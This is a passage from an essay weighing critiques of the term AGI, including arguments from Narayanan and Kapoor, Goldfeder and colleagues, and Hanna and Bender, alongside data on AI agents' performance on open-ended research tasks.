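The distinction between "verifiable" and "open-ended" may not be quite the right one. The training technique had a measurable effect, so the agents knew which number to improve, but they still fell far short. Perhaps the difficulty lies in inventing something when each attempt requires an expensive experiment. OpenAI's own data don't fit the distinction neatly either. Code is usually easier to check than a research idea, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

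Anyone who concludes from test scores that a model beats most people at most tasks assumes that the tested tasks resemble the untested ones. If agents do much worse on open-ended work, a model that beats most people on most benchmarks may not beat them at most of what people do. A critic who accepts this argument should also say what would refute it, such as expert reviewers accepting most of an agent's papers in a repeat of the experiment.

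### AGI as a milestone

Some people think the question of whether AGI has arrived isn't worth answering. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which undoubtedly worked and had immediate consequences. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential, because no level of ability has special significance and businesses take decades to adopt a new technology.

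They say it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI, but that this has more to do with the word than with o3. A much better version of o3 might be able to find anything online and run any program. If someone asked it to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everybody. It would meet some definitions of AGI but probably still fail badly at many real jobs. They suspect that people disagree about o3 because each has a different kind of work in mind, and general ability is much closer to being useful in some kinds than in others.

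Narayanan and Kapoor also find fault with each type of definition. Definitions based on economic impact describe the world more than the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether we allow it to run experiments on people. Definitions based on inner workings, such as real understanding, are hard to test. Those based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that do well on them but may not be useful.

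The argument works well against the idea that the world changes on the day a company announces AGI. The claim that such an announcement has no practical consequences was too strong in May 2025, when Microsoft's rights still depended on an announcement by OpenAI. It has become more accurate since the two companies removed that condition.

A word can be useful without marking a sudden change. People become fluent in French gradually, yet an employer may have good reason to ask whether an applicant is fluent. "AGI" could be useful in the same way if people agreed on roughly what it required.

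### Humans as the model of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, reject the term AGI because they don't think humans are general. They say that a useful definition of the field's goal must be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and that the well-known definitions all fail at least one of these conditions. A definition that covers every computable task isn't achievable, because a system with limited resources can't be good at everything. One that covers only what humans do isn't consistent, because a limited set of tasks isn't general.

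The second objection depends on too literal a reading of "general". A general store doesn't sell everything, and customers aren't misled by the name. Hendrycks and colleagues say exactly which abilities they require, so their definition would work just as well under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because a researcher who thinks of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. That is a reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't show that nobody can tell whether a system has reached this one.

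One proposed alternative to AGI is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also fill gaps in what we can do. But people could disagree about what is "important" as much as they do about what is "general".

### AGI as a myth

The most hostile critics focus on how the term serves the people who use it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term that helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. They argue that it makes a word-predicting program look like a solution to problems such as climate change and gaps in social services, and that it encourages people to neglect other useful research for the sake of a promised age of abundance. They suggest responding to talk of AGI's promise or threat by asking which social or political problems the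 speaker wants to paper over.

In a related argument, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) say that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give good reasons for their goals, including reasons that take society's needs into account.

Hanna and Bender are right that organizations often choose definitions that suit them, and the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is a clear example. This explains why people use the word "AGI", but it doesn't tell us what the systems can do. Hanna and Bender mention that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested using AI against traffic problems and homelessness. Whether or not he called it "AGI", someone would still have to find out whether the software helps.
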